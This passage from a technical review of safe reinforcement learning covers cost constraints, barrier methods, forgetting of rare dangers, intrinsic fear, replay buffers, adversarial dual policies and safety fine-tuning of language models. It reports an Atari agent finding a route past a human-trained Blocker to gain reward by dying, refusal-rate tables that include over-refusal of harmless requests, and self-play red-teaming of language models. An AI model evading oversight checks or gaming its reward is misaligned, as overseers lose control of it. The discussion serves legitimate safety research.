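where α is a setting between 0 and 1. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The added term aims to remove a fraction α of the excess cost at each step. Where the cost changes slowly with the parameters, it takes a larger step, and where the cost changes quickly, it takes a smaller one to avoid overshooting. Because it depends on the current excess, it acts at the first sign of a violation without waiting for λ to build up.

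In a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the method achieved a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for a plain Lagrangian method. For the two-legged runner, however, its return was 2,008, lower than the 2,871 achieved by FOCOPS, an older method that also stayed within the limit.

The method makes better use of the violations an algorithm has already seen, but it does not restore missing information. Its extra term is exactly zero whenever the constraint is satisfied, so it does not counter the drift that leads to the next violation. The method also divides by an estimated gradient. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can become noisy when costs are sparse, so they smooth and clip the resulting weight.

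### Barriers that act before the limit

A logarithmic barrier is meant to stop the drift itself. It subtracts −log(d − J_c) from the expected return, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches d from below. Its gradient is

∇J_c / (d − J_c)

so the weight on the constraint gradient is one over the remaining slack. Halving the slack doubles the weight. The table compares this with the hinge for d = 0.01, using exact gradients. Each entry is the strength of the push away from the edge, against a reward gradient of 1.

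| z | p | Hinge, κ = 100 | Logarithmic barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.4 | undefined |

The barrier stops the agent at z = 2.8, where the violation probability is 0.24%, about a quarter of the agent's budget. Multiplying the barrier by 0.1 lets the agent use 78% of the budget but leaves it less room for error.

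Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. They argue that the constraint term in a Lagrangian method has no effect on the policy until the limit is broken. This is accurate once λ has reached zero, but a little too strong before then, since a multiplier left over from earlier violations can keep acting for a while. Their barrier has a parameter τ. When the slack is at least 1/τ², the penalty is the logarithm divided by τ. Closer to the limit and beyond it, the penalty is a straight line with slope τ, which keeps the gradient finite and still gives the method a gradient to follow if the policy crosses the limit.

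They tested the method on four simulated walking robots with speed limits, setting each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The average cost stayed below the limit for all four. For a one-legged hopper with a limit of 250, the average cost was 239, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 across six training runs. A Lagrangian method averaged 259 ± 40. The hopper's return was about the same under both methods, at 1,342 and 1,307. An older barrier method exceeded the limit for three of the four robots, so a barrier method can still violate its constraint when it has to estimate the barrier's gradient and slack from samples.

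These robots incurred costs in the hundreds per episode, so they always had violations to learn from. The barrier is weak when violations are rare, because it still multiplies ∇J_c. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the agent is at z = 5, where its violation probability is about 0.3 in a million. With exact values, the barrier's gradient has a magnitude of 2.1, twice that of the reward gradient, and would keep the agent safe. But 99.97% of thousand-episode batches contain no violations, and for these the estimated barrier gradient is zero. In the remaining batches, the measured cost is at least a thousand times the limit, so the logarithm is undefined.

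A barrier thus corrects the shape of the penalty but leaves the estimation problem unchanged. It also cannot represent a prohibition, where d = 0. There is then never any slack, so the plain logarithm is undefined for every policy, and Yang and colleagues' version reduces to a fixed penalty with weight τ.

One other part of their method could bring in new information: near the limit, it adds a bonus for actions that strongly affect the expected cost. This should lead the agent to collect more data where the danger is. But the formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises expected cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The agent also has to estimate each action's effect on cost, and it can only learn this from earlier costs.

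### Steering by the remaining budget

Since optimal policies often use the whole budget, an algorithm could also aim for the limit directly. Fan and colleagues' Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient does this by splitting each update into two parts. The first is the reward gradient with its component along the constraint gradient removed, so small steps improve reward without changing cost. The second moves along the constraint gradient in proportion to d − J_c, which lowers the cost when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below. The method has no multiplier that has to grow or can decay.

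Fan and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the cost converges to d. The proof assumes that the length of the constraint gradient has a fixed positive lower bound, which excludes vanishing gradients. In the practical version, the algorithm rescales the estimated constraint gradient to length one. If the estimate is exactly zero, both corrections disappear and only the reward gradient is left. If it is small and mostly noise, rescaling produces a unit-length vector in a nearly random direction. In a standard navigation task, the method earned more reward and stayed closer to the cost limit than two older methods, both of which settled well below it. The method makes better use of a known cost budget, but it works only where the direction of increasing cost can already be estimated from the data. Aiming at the limit is also questionable when the constraint guards against a severe failure,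 since any noise will put the policy above the limit part of the time.

At every step, SB-TRPO, which Kanwar and colleagues designed for prohibitions, calculates the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows. It requires 75% of that reduction and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. This avoids a problem they observed in Constrained Policy Optimization with d = 0. Once that method finds a policy with zero cost, it rejects any update that would raise the cost even temporarily, so it can get stuck with a policy that is safe but useless.

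In the goal-reaching task, 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations and its average return was 1.6, with violating episodes counted as zero. For Constrained Policy Optimization, 86% of episodes were free of violations and the return was −1.3. Across eight tasks, 47% to 100% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations, so in most tasks it had plenty of violations to learn from.

SB-TRPO requires each step to achieve 75% of the largest achievable reduction in cost, but this requirement has no effect once the sampled episodes contain no violations. The estimated constraint gradient is then zero, so the largest achievable reduction is also zero, and the whole step goes to reward. Before accepting a step, the algorithm checks that the estimated cost has not risen, but it makes this estimate by reweighting the costs of the same episodes. If those costs are all zero, the estimate is always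 zero and every step passes the check. SB-TRPO therefore also makes better use of existing cost information but does not restore it when it is missing.

Kanwar and colleagues also tried adding safety critics and reward critics to their method. In a task where the robot had to press buttons, the return rose from 1.9 to 5.0, but the cost rose from 15 to 36. They attribute this to updates that were biased towards risk, because the reward critic was fairly accurate while the cost critic gave weak or delayed feedback about rare events.

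By contrast, *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) adds a term to the linearised constraint that grows with the square of the step, so the threshold restrains the policy even when the constraint gradient is zero. In that case, the longest allowed step is proportional to the square root of the slack. The method requires known constants that limit how quickly the cost can change with the parameters. In the running example, the relevant constant is the greatest curvature of the S-shaped cost curve, about 0.24, a value that the batch of safe episodes did not contain. Starting from a violation probability near zero, the agent may move at most 0.29 units if d = 0.01 and 0.003 units if d is one in a million.

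The guarantee still depends on measuring the slack accurately, which is again difficult when violations are rare. Mestres and colleagues give a bound on the number of episodes needed. Under this bound, estimating the violation probability to within one in a million with 95% confidence would take about six trillion episodes for a binary cost in a one-step problem. The bound applies to any cost of limited size and doesn't use the fact that violations are rare. A bound designed for rare events would require far fewer episodes, though still millions for each update.

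## How agents forget dangers they no longer meet

All of the methods so far learn about danger from violations in recent batches. Most agents committed many violations early in training, but neural networks often forget what they learned from them, so the agents may not keep avoiding danger.

### How the knowledge fades

Early in training, the agent commits many violations, and its network learns which states and actions are dangerous. As the policy improves, violations become rare in new data. Some algorithms discard each batch after one round of updates, so the old violations are gone almost at once. Others keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training samples, but a full buffer overwrites its oldest entries. Eventually nearly all updates come from safe data. The same weights produce predictions for safe and dangerous states, so these updates also shift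 the predictions for dangerous ones, and no data remain to correct them. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting. Once the predicted danger is low enough, the agent tries the dangerous action again.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safety critic predicts that an episode ending at position a is a violation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(a − m))), where m is its estimate of the edge. The true edge is at 5, and the critic has learned m = 5. It now trains with a learning rate of 0.1 on safe episodes that all end at position 3. It predicts a risk of 1.8% there, but the observed cost is always 0, so each update raises m a little. After about 880 updates, m is 6, and the predicted risk at position 5.5, which is over the edge, has fallen from 73% to 27%. After about 7,300 updates, that risk is 5%.

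The drift is faster if the agent relies on the critic. An agent that always stops 2 units short of the estimated edge moves outwards with the estimate and crosses the true edge after about 560 updates. That violation lowers m by 0.2, and the next 55 safe episodes raise it back. The agent then keeps crossing about once every 56 episodes, or 1.8% of the time, which matches the risk the critic predicts at that distance. If a critic trains only on current data, its estimate stops drifting outwards only when the agent keeps committing violations at the predicted rate.

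This critic has only one adjustable parameter, so training on safe data at 3 will also change its prediction at 5.5. A large network can change its predictions in one region while leaving those in another mostly unchanged, so experiments are needed to measure how much it forgets.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018; first released in 2016) named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill forever. The paper studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

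Their first test, Adventure Seeker, is close to the running example. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus random noise of the same size. The reward each turn equals the player's position, which runs from 0 to 1, so it is highest just before the right-hand edge. Falling off either end is a violation and ends the episode. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

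Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F, which predicts whether a state will lead to a violation within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each violation, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer, which it never empties. Other states go into a safe buffer. Every training batch for F takes half its states from each buffer, however rare violations have become. The output of F then enters the target towards which the DQN moves Q(s, a):

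target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − β·F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The fear factor β sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, β was 40 and the reward per turn was at most 1, so a predicted danger of 0.5 carried a penalty equal to 20 turns of the highest possible reward.

Equal sampling keeps F from forgetting, but it also inflates F's output. If danger states make up 0.1% of all stored states, F predicts a risk of about 91% for a state whose true risk is 1%. The output works as a warning signal but not as an estimate of the violation probability.

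The penalty could make the agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues derived a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of it. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy is in danger states for at most a share ε of the time. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most βε. The policy that is best under the penalty earns at least as much penalised reward, and its true reward is no lower than its penalised reward. So the agent loses at most βε per step.

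With β = 40 and ε = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. If the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger states, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. This matters for tasks like the running example, where the reward is highest near the edge. The bound also covers only lost reward, not the number of violations the agent commits.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the results depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, F signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

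They also tested the agent on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a violation. Reward rose in all three. In Asteroids the agent also lost fewer lives than the plain DQN, but in Seaquest it lost about as many.

Better memory may not have been the only cause of the improvement, because intrinsic fear also penalizes the agent several steps before a violation. Intrinsic fear helped even in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where the plain DQN never earned any reward in the time allowed and so had no good policy to forget. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past violations more often, without a fear model, and this did no better than the plain DQN. They concluded that the warning zone before a violation seems to be necessary.

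### A human who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn without a single violation, so they had a person block dangerous actions before they took effect. They defined a violation for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

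A researcher watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a dangerous action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues set it to risk blocking safe actions rather than risk allowing dangerous ones.

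Agents without oversight committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. Agents overseen by the human and then the Blocker committed none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

For comparison, a human supervised other agents only at first. Afterwards, these agents were free to commit violations but received a large penalty for them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any score the agent could gain from a violation. The agents mostly avoided violations, but their violation rate did not appear to be heading toward zero in any of the three games.

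To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move under the Blocker. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most likely one.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Likeliest | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
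| Likeliest | Off | 0 |

The agent attempted catastrophic actions more often when it always took the action it rated most likely, so random choice was not the only cause. The attempts became less frequent only when learning stopped. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

This is good evidence that continued training causes the relapses, but weaker evidence that the lack of violations causes them, since other training instabilities could have the same effect. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) discusses a related phenomenon, policy churn, in which a few updates change an agent's preferred action across a large part of its possible inputs.

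The human labour is the number of seconds a person needs per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per attempted violation and the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 frames and 120 attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many hard-to-reach rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year. A person can therefore train a Blocker quickly only while the agent still attempts violations often.

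### Keeping old violations in the data

An ordinary replay buffer delays forgetting but does not prevent it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, which discards old data, forgot how to park in the first layout as soon as training on the second began. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, which had a buffer of a million steps, could still park in the first layout until about step 1.25 million, when half of the data from that layout had left the buffer. The study measured successful parking rather than violations, but losing old data would also affect what an agent has learned about a danger.

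Forgetting can also occur within a single task. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning in one part of a game can interfere with what the agent has learned in another, and that this is more common than researchers had thought.

One could instead keep a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) did this over a sequence of tasks with 900 million frames and found only slightly more forgetting with a buffer of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million. A small sample works when each task supplies a large share of the data. But if an agent commits 1,000 violations in its first million steps and none in the next 99 million, a random sample of a million steps will contain only about ten of them. A training batch of 32 steps drawn from that sample would include a violation about once in 3,100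 batches.

Rare violations therefore need a separate buffer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) used one to train a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will fall within about the next half second. They draw a fixed share of each training batch from this buffer because the critic could otherwise forget earlier kinds of failure as the policy improves. Under disturbances, the robot fell less often with their method than with two comparison methods. However, their main ablation varies how far ahead the critic predicts rather than the buffer, so the buffer's contribution is unknown.

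Replaying the same few violations can harm learning. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) examined methods that replay the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. It suggests that the simplest version repeats a few steps so much that predictions for other states get worse. Nolle and colleagues point out that updates in algorithms like proximal policy optimization assume the data come from the current policy, so a gradient from an old policy's episode may not improve the current one. A separate critic avoids this problem because it learns from labelled states and doesn't need a policy gradient.

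Another approach, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment, the success rate on earlier layouts fell by 90 percentage points on average without EWC, and by 76 points with EWC at its best setting.

EWC can also preserve unsafe behaviour. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an agent with EWC and no safety term remembered how to earn reward when the task changed, but ignored the safety limit. An agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, which does include the limit, forgot after each change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested more methods in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using robots that lose and regain legs and an arm that must not tip over a coffee mug. They report that existing methods generally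 fail to both respect the constraints and avoid forgetting.

### When a stored predictor goes stale

The fear model, the Blocker and the replay buffer of old violations all assume that future dangers will resemble past ones. Intrinsic fear also assumes that good policies seldom go near a violation, and it needs a person or program to recognise violations after they happen. The Blocker needs a person who can recognise danger beforehand, a game slow enough to interrupt, and a last-moment action that averts the danger. It protects the agent even if the policy has forgotten everything, because it overrides the policy's choice, whereas a fear penalty only makes the dangerous action less attractive. The buffer needs no human watching, but it assumes that the old labels are still correct.

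The Blocker can fail when the agent reaches new states, as it apparently did in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the others, and the Blocker presumably didn't classify it as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

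Here the agent was searching for reward and could find it in any dangerous state the Blocker missed, even though the Blocker had not forgotten anything. A related problem appears in Lipton and colleagues' bound on the reward lost through errors in the fear model. The bound shrinks as the model gets more data, but when the policy changes between updates, it gains a term that grows with the change in which states the agent visits.

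Old labels can also become wrong. A state that led to a crash under a clumsy early policy may be safe for a better one. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before a violation and, unlike Ju and colleagues, discards samples from older policies. This keeps the labels relevant but also removes old violations from the buffer. The conflict is smaller for labels that don't depend on the policy, such as whether a collision occurred, than for labels such as "will crash within 20 steps", which depend on what the policy does next.

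A critic can also be unreliable from the start because its data cover too few actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained on data from a policy optimized only for safety. These data contain few of the actions an agent takes when trying to do a task, such as dragging a bag along a table, but the critic must later evaluate those actions.

### Safety training in language models

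The experiments of Lipton and Saunders used small networks and older algorithms. In the best-documented form of forgetting in language models, violations disappear from the data because a developer trains the model on something else, rather than because the model has become safer.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Under this supervised training, compliance with harmful requests rose in all six task orders. They also tried two remedies that mix 500 stored examples into each task's 5,000. Replay trains the model on stored answers, mostly refusals of harmful requests. Distillation trains it to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders, and the harmless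 requests in it were chosen to look harmful.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

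Training on the tasks alone also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, which suggests that they had become less likely to refuse anything. Replay raised refusals above their original level, but it also made Mistral refuse many harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless questions. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still answered half of the harmful requests.

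These figures may overstate what happens under reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on new tasks and found that models kept more of their earlier abilities with reinforcement learning. The amount they forgot correlated closely with how much their output probabilities changed, and reinforcement learning changed them less. However, those tests covered general abilities, which a model can keep while becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, scores on the three tasks were similar with and without the remedies, even though safety differed.

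Some recent methods use stored failures in reinforcement learning itself. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a second model to monitor a reasoning model's intermediate steps during training. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the method stores the text up to that point so that later training can teach the model to recover from unsafe reasoning. The buffer stays up to date because it follows the model's current failures, but it therefore needs new failures to store.

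*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) suggests a check that takes less compute. Problems that a model always solves provide no learning signal, so training sets them aside, occasionally retests a few, and brings back any that the model now fails. Applied to safety, with eight new answers per prompt, this check would catch a relapse to a 30% violation rate 94% of the time, but a relapse to one violation in 1,000 answers less than 1% of the time.

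## Adversaries that keep violations in the training data

Stored violations become outdated, and a policy that has become safe produces no new ones. In a simulator, where a crash does no harm, a designer can add a second agent whose task is to cause violations. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for simulated robots and proposes a theory of why it is needed, called the safety paradox. In this theory, as a policy becomes safer, its data contain fewer violations, so its safety critic becomes less accurate, and a policy that relies on an inaccurate critic becomes less safe again.

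### The theory

Their critic estimates, for each state x,

F(x) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to the first violation under the current policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.90 if a violation is always 10 steps away and 0.007 if it is always 500 steps away. It is zero if the policy can never violate the constraint from x. The simplest way to estimate F is to run K episodes from x and average the values of γ^N.

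Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the error of this estimate. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of N. If both are finite, the average absolute error, divided by F, is at most

|ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises, γ^μ shrinks and the second term grows. Both terms also grow with σ, but it is less obvious that a safer policy has a larger σ. Theorem 2 addresses this.

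Theorem 2 requires a measure of distance to a violation, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that changes by at most a fixed amount per step. One policy is safer than another in a given state if its next step is less likely to reduce this distance. The theorem applies to states that are far from a violation but from which both policies eventually commit one. It assumes that the time the agent takes to cover the first part of the approach is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest, and that both policies have at least a 50% chance of moving closer at each step. Under these conditions, the safer policy's σ is at least as large as the other's.

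The proof relies on two effects. First, a safer policy more often steps to a state further away, from which the agent has more stretches to cover, each of which adds variance. Second, the direction of the step is uncertain. If the chance of moving closer is w, this adds variance proportional to w(1 − w), which grows as w falls towards 0.5 and shrinks as w falls further. The proof has a gap, because Yang and colleagues change the policy in one state at a time and treat the variance in every other state as unaffected. That isn't strictly true when the agent can pass through the changed state on its way from another one.

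They illustrate the result with a random walk, in which the agent moves one step towards a violation with probability w and one step away otherwise. Starting 10 steps away, it takes 10/(2w − 1) steps on average to reach the violation, with a variance of 10·4w(1 − w)/(2w − 1)³. (Their variance formula starts with 10² instead of 10, but adding the variances of independent steps gives 10. The conclusion is the same either way.) The average is 12.5 steps with a standard deviation of 2.7 at w = 0.9, and 50 steps with a standard deviation of 35 at w = 0.6.

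### Testing the argument

In an even simpler case, every step has the same chance q of a violation. Then F = γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)), and the spread of γ^N also has an exact formula, so the bound can be compared directly with the true error. The table uses γ = 0.99 and a single episode, K = 1.

| q | F | Standard deviation of γ^N | Relative error | Bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
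| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 2.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |

The relative error grows as violations become rarer, as the paradox requires. A critic that has seen only a few episodes will also usually underestimate the danger. At q = 0.001, half of all episodes give a value of γ^N below 0.001, about a hundredth of the true value. The true value is higher because violations come early in a few episodes, and those episodes give much larger values.

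The bound, however, is far too loose to prove this. The average absolute error can never exceed 2F, because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average. A bound above 2 on the relative error is therefore uninformative, and this one already exceeds 2 at q = 0.01. Its second term does not contain K, so running more episodes does not reduce it, whereas the actual error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With 10,000 episodes at q = 0.001, the relative error is about 2%, while the bound is still 2.3 million. The bound is this loose because the proof compares both F and its estimate with γ^μ, which equals neither, and adds up the differences.

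The larger upper bound for a safer policy therefore does not show that its critic is less accurate. A more defensible claim is that a safer policy needs more episodes to reach the same accuracy. To estimate F to within 10%, one episode is enough at q = 0.1, but it takes about 480 at q = 0.001 and 5,000 at q = 0.0001. Yang and colleagues treat K as a constant fixed by the batch size, and under that assumption the relative error does rise as q falls.

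Whether a relative error matters depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. The paper's algorithm compares the critic's estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.1. The absolute error in the table rises at first but then falls, and at q = 0.0001 both F and its typical error are below the threshold. A noisy estimate in a very safe state will therefore seldom change what the agent does.

The theorems leave out a more serious problem because they assume K episodes from every state. A safe policy rarely visits the states next to a violation, so K falls towards zero where the critic's accuracy matters most. The same lack of data leads agents to forget old dangers.

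The theorems also exclude the safest policies. If the random walker moves towards the violation with probability w = 0.4, it has a 98% chance of never getting there. The mean of N is then infinite, so neither theorem applies. The critic's value is still well defined, because γ^N is zero when no violation occurs. A direct calculation gives a relative error of 7.8 for one episode, compared with 0.27 at w = 0.6, so the effect also occurs outside the theorems' conditions.

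In practice, the algorithm updates F(x) without waiting for the episode to end, moving it towards 1 if x is a violation and towards γF(x′) otherwise, where x′ is the next state. Yang and colleagues argue informally that the variance grows for these updates too. In the constant-q example it does, though to a lesser extent. If the critic's value for the next state is already correct, the relative error of a single target rises from 0.03 at q = 0.1 to 0.32 at q = 0.001.

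Neither theorem links the critic's error to the safety of the policy. The evidence for that last step has to come from experiments.

### Feasible dual policy iteration

The algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration, trains two policies. The main policy, which the designer will eventually use, is trained to maximise reward where its critic's value is at most 0.1 and to minimise that value elsewhere. The other policy, which Yang and colleagues call the dual policy, is trained to maximise the value of its own critic, and therefore to reach violations quickly.

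The dual policy acts only when violations are scarce. The algorithm keeps a running average of how often the main critic classifies the agent's state as safe. When this average exceeds 0.95, the dual policy collects half of all new samples. Otherwise, the main policy collects them all. The total number of samples stays the same, so the extra violations require no extra simulation.

Mixing in these samples would make the environment seem more dangerous for the main policy than it is. To correct this, the algorithm multiplies each sample from the dual policy by an importance weight. For each action in the episode so far, it divides the action's probability under the main policy by its probability under the dual policy, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight. If the dual policy swerves towards an obstacle with probability 0.5 and the main policy would do so with probability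 0.1, that step contributes a factor of 0.2. Three such steps in a row give a weight of 0.008.

Over a long episode the product can easily fall to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. The algorithm enforces a limit of 5 in each direction with Lagrange multipliers. This limit is generous, because a policy that stayed at it would shrink the typical weight by a factor of about 150 at every step, and after a few steps its data would hardly count. The dual policy's violations are informative only if they come early in the episode or if it stays much closer to the main policy than the limit requires.

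In the running example, a divergence of 5 allows a dual policy with the same noise to aim up to 3.16 units further out. If the main policy aims at 0 and the edge is at 5, a dual policy at that limit crosses the edge in 3.3% of its episodes. If it collects 500 of the 1,000 episodes in a batch, it produces 16 or 17 crossings on average, compared with 0.0003 expected from 1,000 episodes of the main policy. With the edge at 50, it would produce none. The dual policy's data therefore make it possible to distinguish the two boundaries, which looked identical in the main policy's data, but only because the dual policy crosses the nearer one.

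### Results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In eight of them, a wheeled robot, of one of two types, has to reach a goal, push an object, press buttons or drive in circles without breaking a safety rule. In the other six, simulated walkers and swimmers have to stay below a speed limit. The cost limit was zero for every task, and each run lasted two million steps.

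Averaged over the 14 tasks, the method had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms in the main comparison, and its return was close to the highest. Several other algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization, learn only from fresh batches and may have needed more than two million steps. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode and the average return over the last tenth of training, with standard deviations across five runs.

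| Task | Cost without dual policy | Cost with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, push object | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Two-legged runner, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The difference is clear in the first task but uncertain in the second, where an algorithm with a plain fixed penalty did about as well, with a cost of 0.38 and a return of 21.1. The runner reached zero cost without an adversary, which contradicts any strong form of the paradox. A speed limit may be easier for a network to retain than the layout of a field of hazards, because whether the robot breaks the limit depends on a single quantity.

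By the end of training, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all tasks without the dual policy, and about ten times that share in most of them with it. These figures ignore the samples' importance weights, so the gain in usable information is probably smaller. The store had room for all two million samples that a run produced, so old violations stayed in it but made up a shrinking share.

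Yang and colleagues measured the critics' errors by comparing predictions with actual outcomes on 100,000 states in each of four navigation tasks. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and were more widely spread without it. The training curves also fit the proposed mechanism. The cost kept spiking without the dual policy, even near the end of training, but stayed close to zero with it.

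This is good evidence that deliberate violations help, but weaker evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that increasing the number of violating samples is the only way to break the paradox. They argue that replaying important samples more often cannot help much when such samples are rare, but none of their comparison methods did this or kept violations in a separate buffer, as intrinsic fear does.

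Keeping more violations in the training data does not always reduce the agent's cost. A further test on eight of the tasks varied the share of safe situations at which the dual policy becomes active. Average cost, as a fraction of an unconstrained agent's, was 0.020 with a share of 0.5, 0.001 with 0.9 and 0.007 with 0.98. Almost all of the 0.020 came from one task, in which a car pushes an object. Doubling the divergence limit to 10 raised the average cost from 0.003 to 0.060, and the robot earned almost no return in the car task.

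Yang and colleagues state that their adversary is suitable only for training in a simulator, where only the final policy, which is then used in the real world, has to be safe. For training in the real world, where every intermediate policy also has to be safe, they point to methods that learn a model of the environment and allow violations only inside that model.

### Language models that attack themselves

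A language model's harmful answers hurt nobody if they stay inside the training system, so developers can provoke as many as they like. Usually, people or programs first collect prompts that get harmful answers from the model (red-teaming), and developers then train the model to resist those prompts. The prompts are fixed during training, so the model soon resists nearly all of them, and the safety signal vanishes. Several recent systems instead train an attacker, which writes the prompts, together with the defender, which answers them.

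Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, call their version Self-RedTeam. One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. A reward r between −1 and 1 scores each pair of prompt and answer, and the two roles pursue opposite goals:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[ r(prompt, answer) ]

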